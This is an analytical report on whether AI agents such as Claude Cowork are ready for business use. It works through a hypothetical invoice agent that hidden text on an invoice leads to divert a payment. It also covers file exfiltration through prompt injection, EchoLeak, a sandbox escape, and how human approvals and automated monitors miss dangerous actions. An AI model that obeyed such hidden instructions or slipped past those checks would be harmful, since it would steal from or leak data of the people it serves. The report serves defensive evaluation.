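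Only security engineers can claim guarantees that extend to unknown attacks. But these guarantees apply to particular rules, and a company can choose the wrong ones. Independent adaptive tests of systems like Progent are fewer and weaker than the tests that broke the filters. If attackers regularly caused large losses through actions the rules allowed, enforced limits would look much less adequate as a test of readiness. The engineers would have reason to relax their position if someone built a model that kept instructions and data apart by design, proved that outside text could not choose its actions, and showed that it was still good at office work.

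Researchers can apply the rule of three more confidently to ordinary errors, because last month's genuine invoices are a reasonable sample of next month's. They have no such sample of future attacks, so to extend the method to prompt injection they would need evidence that success rates in adaptive tests predict the losses companies later suffer.

People who put organisational controls first can argue that a new method of attack may make any test result outdated, so a company must be able to notice and stop attacks that its defences miss. This argument would be somewhat weaker if a defence withstood several years of well-funded independent attacks, but it would still apply to failures without an attacker, such as the fault that made the agent pay every invoice twice.

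## Whether human approval can make up for weak defences

If nobody can guarantee that the invoice agent will ignore a hidden note, the manufacturer could have a clerk approve its payments. Vendors tell users to confirm purchases, READY sends doubtful cases to reviewers, and governance frameworks recommend approval for irreversible actions. These safeguards all depend on the person noticing a bad action. In experiments, people often missed one among routine actions, but they did better when something showed them where to look.

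Companies already rely heavily on people to check agents' work. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed practitioners about 86 agents in production or pilot use. Of these agents, 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran fewer than five. People checked whether the outputs were right in 74% of cases, although only 31 respondents answered that question. The percentages may not describe agents today, because the answers date from 2025 and came largely through the researchers' own networks and events. They also don't measure how well people check the work.

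People tend to give an agent more freedom as they get used to it. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that new users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so some of them probably no longer approve each step and instead step in when something looks wrong.

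### When the agent asks

An agent can ask for approval before every action or only risky ones. A person can instead check the finished work, or an automated check can replace the person. Claude Cowork offers three modes. Users also set a permission for each tool in a connector, which links Claude to an outside service such as email. If the manufacturer's payment tool were part of a connector, the settings in Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* would work as follows.

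| Mode | Tool set to "Needs approval" | Tool set to "Always allow" | Tool set to "Always ask" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manually approve | Claude asks first | Payment goes ahead | Claude asks first |
| Automatically approve | Payment goes ahead unless an automated check flags it | Payment goes ahead without the check, unless the connector marks the tool as destructive | Claude asks first |
| Skip all approvals | Payment goes ahead | Payment goes ahead | Claude asks first |

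The agent could therefore still send payments without asking a clerk who chose "Manually approve" if somebody had set the tool to "Always allow". "Always ask" is the safest setting for payments, but Anthropic is still rolling it out. It covers only the tool the user selects, so a second tool that could send money would need the same setting.

"Automatically approve" is becoming the default on individual and Team plans, while most new tasks on Enterprise plans start in "Manually approve". For work that involves money, Anthropic advises users to review what Claude does or switch to manual approval. According to Anthropic, members on Team and Enterprise plans must by default give approval once per task for connector tools that can make changes. One approval may therefore cover all the payments in a task such as processing the day's invoices.

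OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to ask for confirmation before actions such as purchases and emails. In OpenAI's July 2025 tests, the agent asked in 91.0% of the cases where it should have, a figure the company considers an underestimate. It asked before every financial transaction and 99.9% of high-stakes messages. These figures don't measure whether the user then makes the right decision. OpenAI also classifies these as tests of the agent's own mistakes, so they are weak evidence that an agent would still ask after a hidden note had misled it.

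### How often people catch a bad request

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably for safe commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they read plans more closely, although they may also reject a plan because they prefer a different one.

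Anthropic's controlled test is stronger evidence. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replaced a permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had no project of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than usual, but they also knew somebody was evaluating them. Anthropic used the result to justify making its automated check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome.

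People did much better in another experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry spend a simulated day with an assistant. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a trip budget. Yan compared three arrangements.

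| Arrangement | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person decides on every action | 18 | 59.6% |
| An automated check refers risky actions to the person | 10 | 53.9% |
| The person sets rules in advance | 10.9 on average | About 40% |

The 59.6% may be so much higher than Anthropic's 13.6% because Yan described each action in plain language and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds. The manufacturer's clerk would be more like Anthropic's testers, who each faced one dangerous command among many ordinary ones.

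Asking less often did not make people more careful. The automated check referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, and users approved them 46% of the time. The people who set rules could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, including spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The manufacturer could make the same mistake by weakening "never pay an account outside the approved list" to "ask before paying one".

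Approval requests can also leave out important information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent take every action without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises anything hidden in that script. Similarly, a clerk asked "Approve payment batch 17?" could not see from the request where the money was going.

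Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar approval requests and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. The paper suggests that these requests should show whether the user could recover from the action.

### Checking finished work

Reviewing a result avoids constant interruptions, but people can be confident in a result that is wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete short programming tasks with an agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained an error but passed the automatic checks. Although the researchers had warned everyone that these checks covered only basic functions, participants fixed the error in only 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

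Advanced programmers fixed 57.1% of the hidden errors, compared with 16.7% for beginners, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not.

People readily found errors when the automatic checks failed visibly, but the extra caution this prompted seems to have faded quickly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden errors in tasks that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that occasional visible failures would not keep a clerk alert for a month.

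Dissanayake and colleagues connect their work to research on automation bias, people's tendency to defer to an automated recommendation instead of looking for information themselves. Reliable systems make this worse because people monitor them less. Bainbridge, writing on the "ironies of automation", noted that people who only supervise a system also get less of the practice they need when it fails. A clerk who has approved the agent's payments for a year may no longer know the suppliers well enough to notice an odd payment.

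A clerk who saw green ticks for the supplier, amount and order on the hostile invoice would be in much the same position as the programmers whose code had passed its tests.

### An automated check instead of a person

In Anthropic's test, an automated check called auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers refused six of the 116 commands it allowed. Adding the testers' refusals to auto mode's would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

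Auto mode has a particular weakness with payments. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the model that checks actions receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic designed it this way so that hidden text could not influence the checking model directly, but this also prevents the model from checking where a detail came from. It would receive the clerk's request to process the invoices and a call to pay €4,800 to a certain account, but nothing to show whether the account number came from the company's records or from white text on the invoice.

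If the classifier that scans the invoice misses the note, the payment could look exactly like what the clerk asked for. Giving the check a list of known accounts might help, but a company with such a list can use ordinary software to compare the numbers.

Anthropic also tested an earlier version of auto mode on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than users wanted, and the check missed 17% of them. In most of the misses the company examined, the check identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic has since strengthened auto mode. On synthetic attacks by the safety firm Apollo Research, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

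### Asking users to spot an attack

When Anthropic released Cowork in January 2026, its help page told users to monitor Claude for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". Willison objected that this was unfair to non-programmers. They may not know what an injection looks like or which of an agent's many commands are normal. Anthropic's current safety guidance still contains this advice.

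Vendors can reply that automated checks and narrower permissions leave users with less to watch. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, because "confirmation fatigue is real". But he notes that auto mode let through 11% of the dangerous commands. In March he had written that he was unconvinced by protections that rely on AI, because they can behave differently each time. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

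Narrower permissions are the stronger part of the reply because they change what the user has to check. An accounts clerk cannot reasonably search 1,000 invoices for injected text, but can find out whether a supplier has really changed banks.

### Scheduled tasks

Watching an agent work gives some protection against manipulative website designs. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people who supervised an agent were less likely to fall for these designs in 14 of 16 tasks, often because they stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. But they focused on the agent's path and noticed less of the rest of the page, and some missed actions because the screen changed too quickly.

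OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent with a Watch Mode designed to pause the agent on sensitive sites, such as online banks, when the user became inactive or left the conversation. Scheduled tasks, by contrast, are meant to run while the user is away. According to Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork*, these tasks can run in the cloud while the user's computer is asleep. The user chooses the approval mode in advance and reviews the results afterwards.

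Suppose the invoice agent runs at 2 a.m. If the payment tool is set to "Always ask", the task may wait for an answer or finish without paying. If it is set to "Always allow", the agent may send the money before anyone is awake to check the payment. Anthropic specifies in its documentation for scheduled tasks in Claude Code that the saved prompt cannot count as approval for actions during a run. This is sensible because a clerk who wrote "pay the new invoices" in March could not have approved an account number that arrived in June.

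Anthropic advises against scheduling purchases or other actions that are hard to undo. The manufacturer could follow that advice and still save time by letting the agent read invoices and fill the payment queue overnight, as long as only a clerk could release the payments in the morning.

### Approving a changed bank account

Human approval adds protection if the reviewer sees the agent's actual action, has enough time and independent information to check it, and can still refuse or undo it. The table compares two ways of handling the hostile invoice, using illustrative times.

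| Condition | A clerk approves the agent's summary | Software flags a new account and a clerk investigates |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the true action | Sees "€4,800, packaging supplier" but no account number | Sees the account in the payment call next to the one on file |
| Has independent information | Has only the invoice and the agent's explanation | Calls the supplier on a number already on file |
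| Has enough time | About one minute for each of 1,000 payments | Ten minutes for each of 20 flagged payments |
| Can refuse or undo | Only until the payment leaves the queue | Software holds the payment until the clerk decides |

The summary does not meet the first two conditions, and giving the clerk more time would not fix that. If the clerk asked the agent why the account had changed, the agent might repeat the hidden note's claim that the finance department had approved it. Showing the full account number would help only if the clerk compared it with the one on file.

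Making twenty calls about flagged payments would also take less time than looking at every payment for one minute, just over three hours a month compared with nearly 17. The clerk would have a specific reason to doubt each flagged payment, much as the programmers did when their checks visibly failed.

In the vendors' calculation, with 2,000 invoices a month and a 28% attack success rate, the expected fraud was $28,000, compared with savings of about $5,000. Having a clerk spend one minute checking each payment would cost $1,000 and reduce the savings to $4,000. The clerk would then have to stop about 86% of the diverted payments for the agent to break even. Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. Checking payments is a different job, and a clerk might do much better, but the manufacturer should not assume a rate near 86% without testing it.

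It could run such a test by adding invoices with false account changes to the clerks' normal work, in a copy of the payment system that cannot reach the bank. If the clerks stopped all 30 false invoices, the rule of three would put the share they miss below about 10%, as long as those invoices resembled real attacks.

The second arrangement works only if the payment software prevents the agent from releasing payments or editing the approved list. Otherwise, a hidden note could lead the agent to bypass the clerk. Human approval can therefore make up for a model that sometimes follows hidden instructions, but not for payment software that lets the model act without approval.

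## Whether leaving preview shows that an agent is ready

Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork spent 87 days as a research preview in early 2026. A company that waited for general availability would have gained better administrative controls and fuller contract terms. Central records of the agent's work took another four months to arrive, and Anthropic still gives much the same warnings about prompt injection.

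### The preview and the stolen files

Anthropic launched Cowork on 12 January 2026 for subscribers to its Max plans, which cost $100 or $200 a month. *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company built it in about a week and a half, largely with its own coding agent. Anthropic warned at launch that agent safety was "still an active area of development in the industry". Subscribers to the $20 Pro plan got Cowork four days later, and business customers had it by February. Anthropic switched it on by default for organisations, so staff could be using a preview that nobody at their company had chosen to adopt.

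Two days after the launch, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated that files could be stolen through the gap in Cowork's list of permitted domains. The test user gave Cowork a folder of confidential property files and a document of the kind people download from online forums. Hidden instructions in the document led Cowork to send the attacker's account a loan estimate containing financial figures and parts of Social Security numbers. Cowork did not ask the user to approve the transfer. PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, a small model, for this test, but the more resistant Claude Opus 4.5 leaked customer records in another.

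The researcher Johann Rehberger had already reported this weakness in an earlier Claude product, and according to PromptArmor, Anthropic had acknowledged it without fixing it. The case therefore does little to support the argument that vendors must release agents early to find their faults, although the publicity may have sped up the fix.

Anthropic soon confirmed plans to change the isolated environment Cowork ran in, as Apostol (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*. In May, Anthropic wrote in *How we contain Claude across products* that it had fixed the flaw and that protection within the model would never be 100% effective.

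### What changed on 9 April

During the preview, Anthropic told organisations that needed audit trails not to "enable Cowork for regulated workloads". According to the March 2026 version of its *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, Cowork's activity did not appear in audit logs, data exports or the Compliance API, which lets a company's compliance staff retrieve records of how employees use Claude.

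Cowork kept its conversation history on each user's computer, where administrators could not manage or export it centrally. If the hostile invoice had diverted a payment in March, the manufacturer might have had a log of the agent's tool activity, provided it had set one up, but it would have needed the clerk's computer to read the conversation.

Anthropic made Cowork generally available on 9 April. *Anthropic Opens Claude Cowork to All Paid Plans on macOS, Windows* (Abdullahi, 2026) described this as a move "from an experiment to a mainstream product in a matter of months". Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* announced six features for organisations. The table shows how far each would have helped against the hostile invoice, assuming the manufacturer's payment tool was part of a connector.

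| Feature | What it does | Help against the hostile invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Role-based access controls (Enterprise only) | Turn Cowork on for chosen teams | Fewer people can connect an agent to the accounts mailbox |
| Group spend limits | Cap what each team spends on Claude | None, because the cap does not apply to payments to suppliers |
| Usage analytics | Show who uses Cowork and which connectors they use | Very little |
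| Expanded OpenTelemetry | Sends events such as tool calls and approvals to the company's monitoring software | Security staff may notice the payment afterwards |
| Zoom connector | Brings in meeting summaries and transcripts | None, and it adds another source of outsiders' words |
| Per-tool connector controls | Block chosen actions in a connector across the organisation | Can stop the agent from using the payment tool |

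The per-tool controls are an enforced limit. An administrator could let the agent read purchase orders but block the tool that queues payments, so a hidden note could not make the agent move money through that tool. For this one purpose, waiting until 9 April would have made the manufacturer considerably safer.

The announcement also gives reason to doubt that the preview tested Cowork on business-critical work. Anthropic observed that operations, marketing, finance and legal teams were giving Cowork "the work that surrounds their most critical tasks", such as project updates and research. A finance team that spent three months using it for presentations would have learned little about whether it could pay suppliers.

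The same models would also have processed the hostile invoice the day before general availability and the day after. Anthropic's *Release notes* date Claude Opus 4.6 to 5 February and Opus 4.7 to 16 April. Any improvement in resistance from Opus 4.7 therefore came a week after Cowork left preview, and would have come then even if Cowork had stayed in preview.

### When the records caught up

On 11 August, 124 days after Cowork became generally available, Anthropic announced that the Compliance API would cover it. Anthropic acknowledged in *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* that the change "closes a gap". Coverage began as a beta for Enterprise customers. The coverage became generally available on 26 August, according to *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026), a guide from Harmonic Security, a vendor that offers to help customers secure Cowork.

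The records contain prompts, responses and tool calls, with the user's verified identity and the time. If a payment were diverted, the manufacturer could use them to find the account number in the payment tool call and identify the session it came from. Harmonic Security advises companies to switch on the Compliance API before they roll out Cowork, because the API's activity feed does not include events from before it was switched on.

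Anthropic's audit log, a separate product, still omitted Cowork in September 2026. Its list of recorded events includes sign-ins, invitations, uploaded files and renamed conversations, but no events specific to Cowork. Harmonic Security's September update reports the same gap. The Compliance API now gives Enterprise customers a central record of who did what and when, but a company that gave its auditors only the audit log would leave out most of the agent's work.

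Customers on the cheaper Team plan can stream Cowork's events through OpenTelemetry, a standard way of sending activity data to monitoring software. Anthropic warns, as it did during the preview, that the stream does not replace audit logging for compliance.

Other gaps remain for sessions that run on employees' own computers. Enterprise administrators can retrieve these sessions but cannot delete them centrally. Cowork's isolated environment also kept out the security software that companies use to monitor their computers. Anthropic now lets a company run that software inside the environment, but only as a beta on macOS and Windows.

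Harmonic Security also could not find a statement from Anthropic on whether Anthropic's independent security audits cover Cowork, and it recommends asking for one in writing. A buyer should ask even if the vendor displays a certificate, because an audit of the vendor's older products may not cover a new agent.

### What a healthcare customer must configure

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires a hospital to have a business associate agreement with any vendor that handles patients' information on its behalf. Anthropic's *Business Associate Agreements (BAA) for Commercial Customers* excluded Cowork as a beta feature. That text was still online on 28 April, although Anthropic had last edited it before Cowork left preview. In mid-September, Harmonic Security still described Cowork as outside the agreement.

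Anthropic now covers Cowork under conditions that it explains in *HIPAA-ready Enterprise plans* and related guidance. A hospital would have to take these steps:

1. Its Primary Owner, the top administrator of an Enterprise account, accepts the agreement and enables HIPAA. The hospital cannot reverse this in its settings.
2. The Primary Owner applies a further HIPAA configuration to Cowork and to Claude Code, the coding agent. Anthropic offers this only to customers with an Anthropic account team, and the Primary Owner cannot remove it later.
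3. An administrator turns Cowork on, since it is off by default in organisations that have enabled HIPAA.
4. The hospital turns on the Compliance API if it needs session records. It can read them there for up to 30 days, so it must copy out anything it has to keep longer.
5. Staff keep patients' information out of every feature that the agreement does not cover.

The agreement does not cover Cowork without the further configuration. A hospital that only enabled HIPAA could still turn Cowork on, and its staff might reasonably assume that it was covered.

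With the configuration in place, Anthropic divides Cowork's features as follows.

| Status | Examples |
|---|---|
| Covered | Sessions in the desktop app, web search, scheduled tasks on the user's computer, "Automatically approve" mode |
| Available but not covered | Connectors such as Gmail and Google Drive, Claude in Chrome, skills (saved instructions for particular tasks) |
| Unavailable | Cloud sessions, the built-in browser, computer use, "Skip all approvals" mode |

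Under these rules, a hospital could not use an invoice agent that reads its Gmail account if the invoices name patients. The hospital could instead save the invoices in a folder on an employee's computer and let Cowork read them there. It would still need a separate way to pay the invoices, because the agreement does not cover a payment tool that Cowork reaches through a connector.

Anthropic points out that "covered means only that your BAA applies", so the hospital has to decide for itself whether a covered feature is safe enough. For example, it may let Cowork approve its own actions while handling patients' records, even though a hidden note could still mislead the agent. But the configuration also improves security by removing the built-in browser and computer use, which could expose Cowork to outside text and let it act on that text. Healthcare customers therefore get a more restricted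 agent than Anthropic's other customers.

### The warnings that remain

In March, Anthropic described the risk of prompt injection in Cowork as "non-zero". It used the same word in its November safety guidance: "the chances of an attack are still non-zero". The word is accurate, but it doesn't show how large the risk is, since it would be true of an attack that succeeded once in three attempts or once in a million.

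The practical advice in the November guidance is more useful. Cowork can use a browser built into the desktop app or the user's own Chrome browser. Anthropic writes, "we strongly advise against using either to manage or take actions involving sensitive information". A clerk who had Cowork log in to the company's bank and release payments would go against that advice.

Anthropic also tells users to avoid giving Cowork access to sensitive local files, "like financial documents". Willison quoted the same sentence from Anthropic's help page on the day Cowork launched. If the manufacturer keeps its invoices in a folder that Cowork can open, it is going against this advice, just as it would have been in January.

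One default became less strict after the preview. Harmonic Security found that by September the browser controls no longer blocked banking and investment sites but asked for the user's permission instead. A company that wants those sites blocked has to add them to its own list.

Although the warnings stayed the same, security improved over several months as Anthropic released new models and added safeguards. Harmonic Security cites an Anthropic test in which attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time against Opus 4.5, the model Willison used in Cowork on launch day. Against Opus 5, released in July, they succeeded 3.8% of the time, and none succeeded once Anthropic added its safeguards.

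New weaknesses also appeared after the preview. In July, *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that experts had shown how Cowork could break out of its isolation and reach files on a Mac, and that Anthropic had partially mitigated the problem.

### Syracuse University's decision

Syracuse University, which has an Enterprise account with Anthropic, disabled the agent for everyone during the preview. In February 2026, the university's *Claude Cowork* gave staff and students six reasons for the decision. The table compares these reasons with what Anthropic had changed by general availability and by November.

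| Syracuse's reason | At general availability, 9 April | By November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The audit log and Compliance API do not cover Cowork | Still true | The Compliance API covers it; the audit log did not in September |
| Conversation history stays on users' computers, outside the university's retention rules | Still true | Administrators can retrieve local sessions but not delete them |
| Users may give Cowork sensitive files | Still possible | Still possible, but administrators can restrict which folders users connect |
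| Prompt injection | Still possible, but administrators can block some actions | Still possible, with more resistant models |
| One switch controls Cowork for the whole organisation | Resolved for Enterprise customers | Resolved for Enterprise customers |
| Cowork is a research preview | Resolved | Resolved |

General availability fully resolved only two of the six concerns, one of which was that Cowork was labeled a research preview. Syracuse called the missing records its most critical concern, and Anthropic didn't address it until August. If the university had relied on general availability alone, it would have turned Cowork on four months before it could retrieve central transcripts of what the agent did.

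Syracuse based its published reasons largely on Anthropic's documentation and gave no failure rate from its own tests. It did not need a failure rate to judge the lack of central records, because an organisation that must be able to investigate incidents cannot rely on an agent without them, however accurate the agent is. The university continued to offer Claude's ordinary chat and Claude Code, for which it had audit coverage, so it was judging this product rather than Anthropic as a whole.

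The university's approach also kept some departments from using Cowork for harmless work, such as sorting public documents, that they could probably have done safely. The single switch forced the university to enable Cowork for everyone or no one, but after 9 April it could have let a small group try the agent on such work while it waited for better records.

### Whether Cowork is typical

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and documents. It had been generally available for about 19 months when researchers at Aim Security disclosed a flaw called EchoLeak in June 2025. An attacker could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When Copilot later drew on that email to answer a question, it could leak internal information to the attacker, even if the employee had not clicked on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it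 had not affected any customers.

EchoLeak is stronger evidence than the Cowork theft that a finished product can be vulnerable to prompt injection, because PromptArmor tested Cowork while it was still a preview. PromptArmor's *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control* describes a similar weakness in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork that exposed Outlook mail and SharePoint files.

OpenAI's advice on its Atlas browser resembles Anthropic's early advice on Cowork. When OpenAI launched Atlas in October 2025, it offered the browser to businesses as a beta and recommended caution with regulated, confidential or production data. In both cases the early-stage label came with a useful compliance warning, and a buyer who ignored it would have missed a real limitation. However, Cowork's label changed before the Compliance API was available for it, so waiting for the change would not have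 been enough for a buyer who needed that API.

Vendors sometimes hold back a release on security grounds, which gives buyers some reason to trust their decisions. *How we contain Claude across products* gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic decided not to ship in April 2026 because of the damage it could do. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which it described as a model of the same class made safe for general use. But the decision to hold back Mythos Preview concerned the model's abilities, and Anthropic released Cowork as a preview despite knowing about the weakness that PromptArmor then demonstrated.

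A full release can also be interrupted. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 three days after launching it and restored access on 1 July. A company that had tested its agent with Fable 5 would have had to either switch to another model for almost three weeks and retest the agent, or return the work to its staff.

These cases involve prominent products from a few large vendors, and security firms have a reason to publicise the flaws they find. The cases therefore cannot show how often generally available agents have serious weaknesses, or whether agents in general become safer when they leave preview. But EchoLeak alone shows that a generally available agent can have a serious prompt-injection flaw.

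### What general availability is worth

Many buyers still have good reason to wait until an agent leaves preview. The vendor then supports it, and administrators often get the controls they need to offer it to hundreds of people. The contract also improves, because Anthropic's $1,000 cap on liability no longer applies. A company with no security team may have few other ways to judge whether an agent is ready, and waiting at least gives outside researchers time to find obvious flaws.

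The preview label is harder to apply to a product that keeps gaining features. Anthropic introduced computer use in Cowork as a research preview in March, and it was still in beta for Team and Enterprise customers in November. In July, Anthropic began running Cowork sessions on its own servers, initially as a beta. A company that assessed Cowork in April had therefore assessed an agent that ran its code on employees' computers. Anthropic's preview terms cover any service in beta, so the $1,000 cap might still apply to a loss caused by a beta feature in the finished product.

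The manufacturer would therefore do better to check each feature its invoice agent uses than to rely on Cowork's overall status. If the agent reads invoices from a folder and drafts payments for a clerk, general availability on 9 April gave the company a practical reason to start, because an administrator could now block the payment tool. As of November, Anthropic still advises against using the agent to log in to the bank through a browser.
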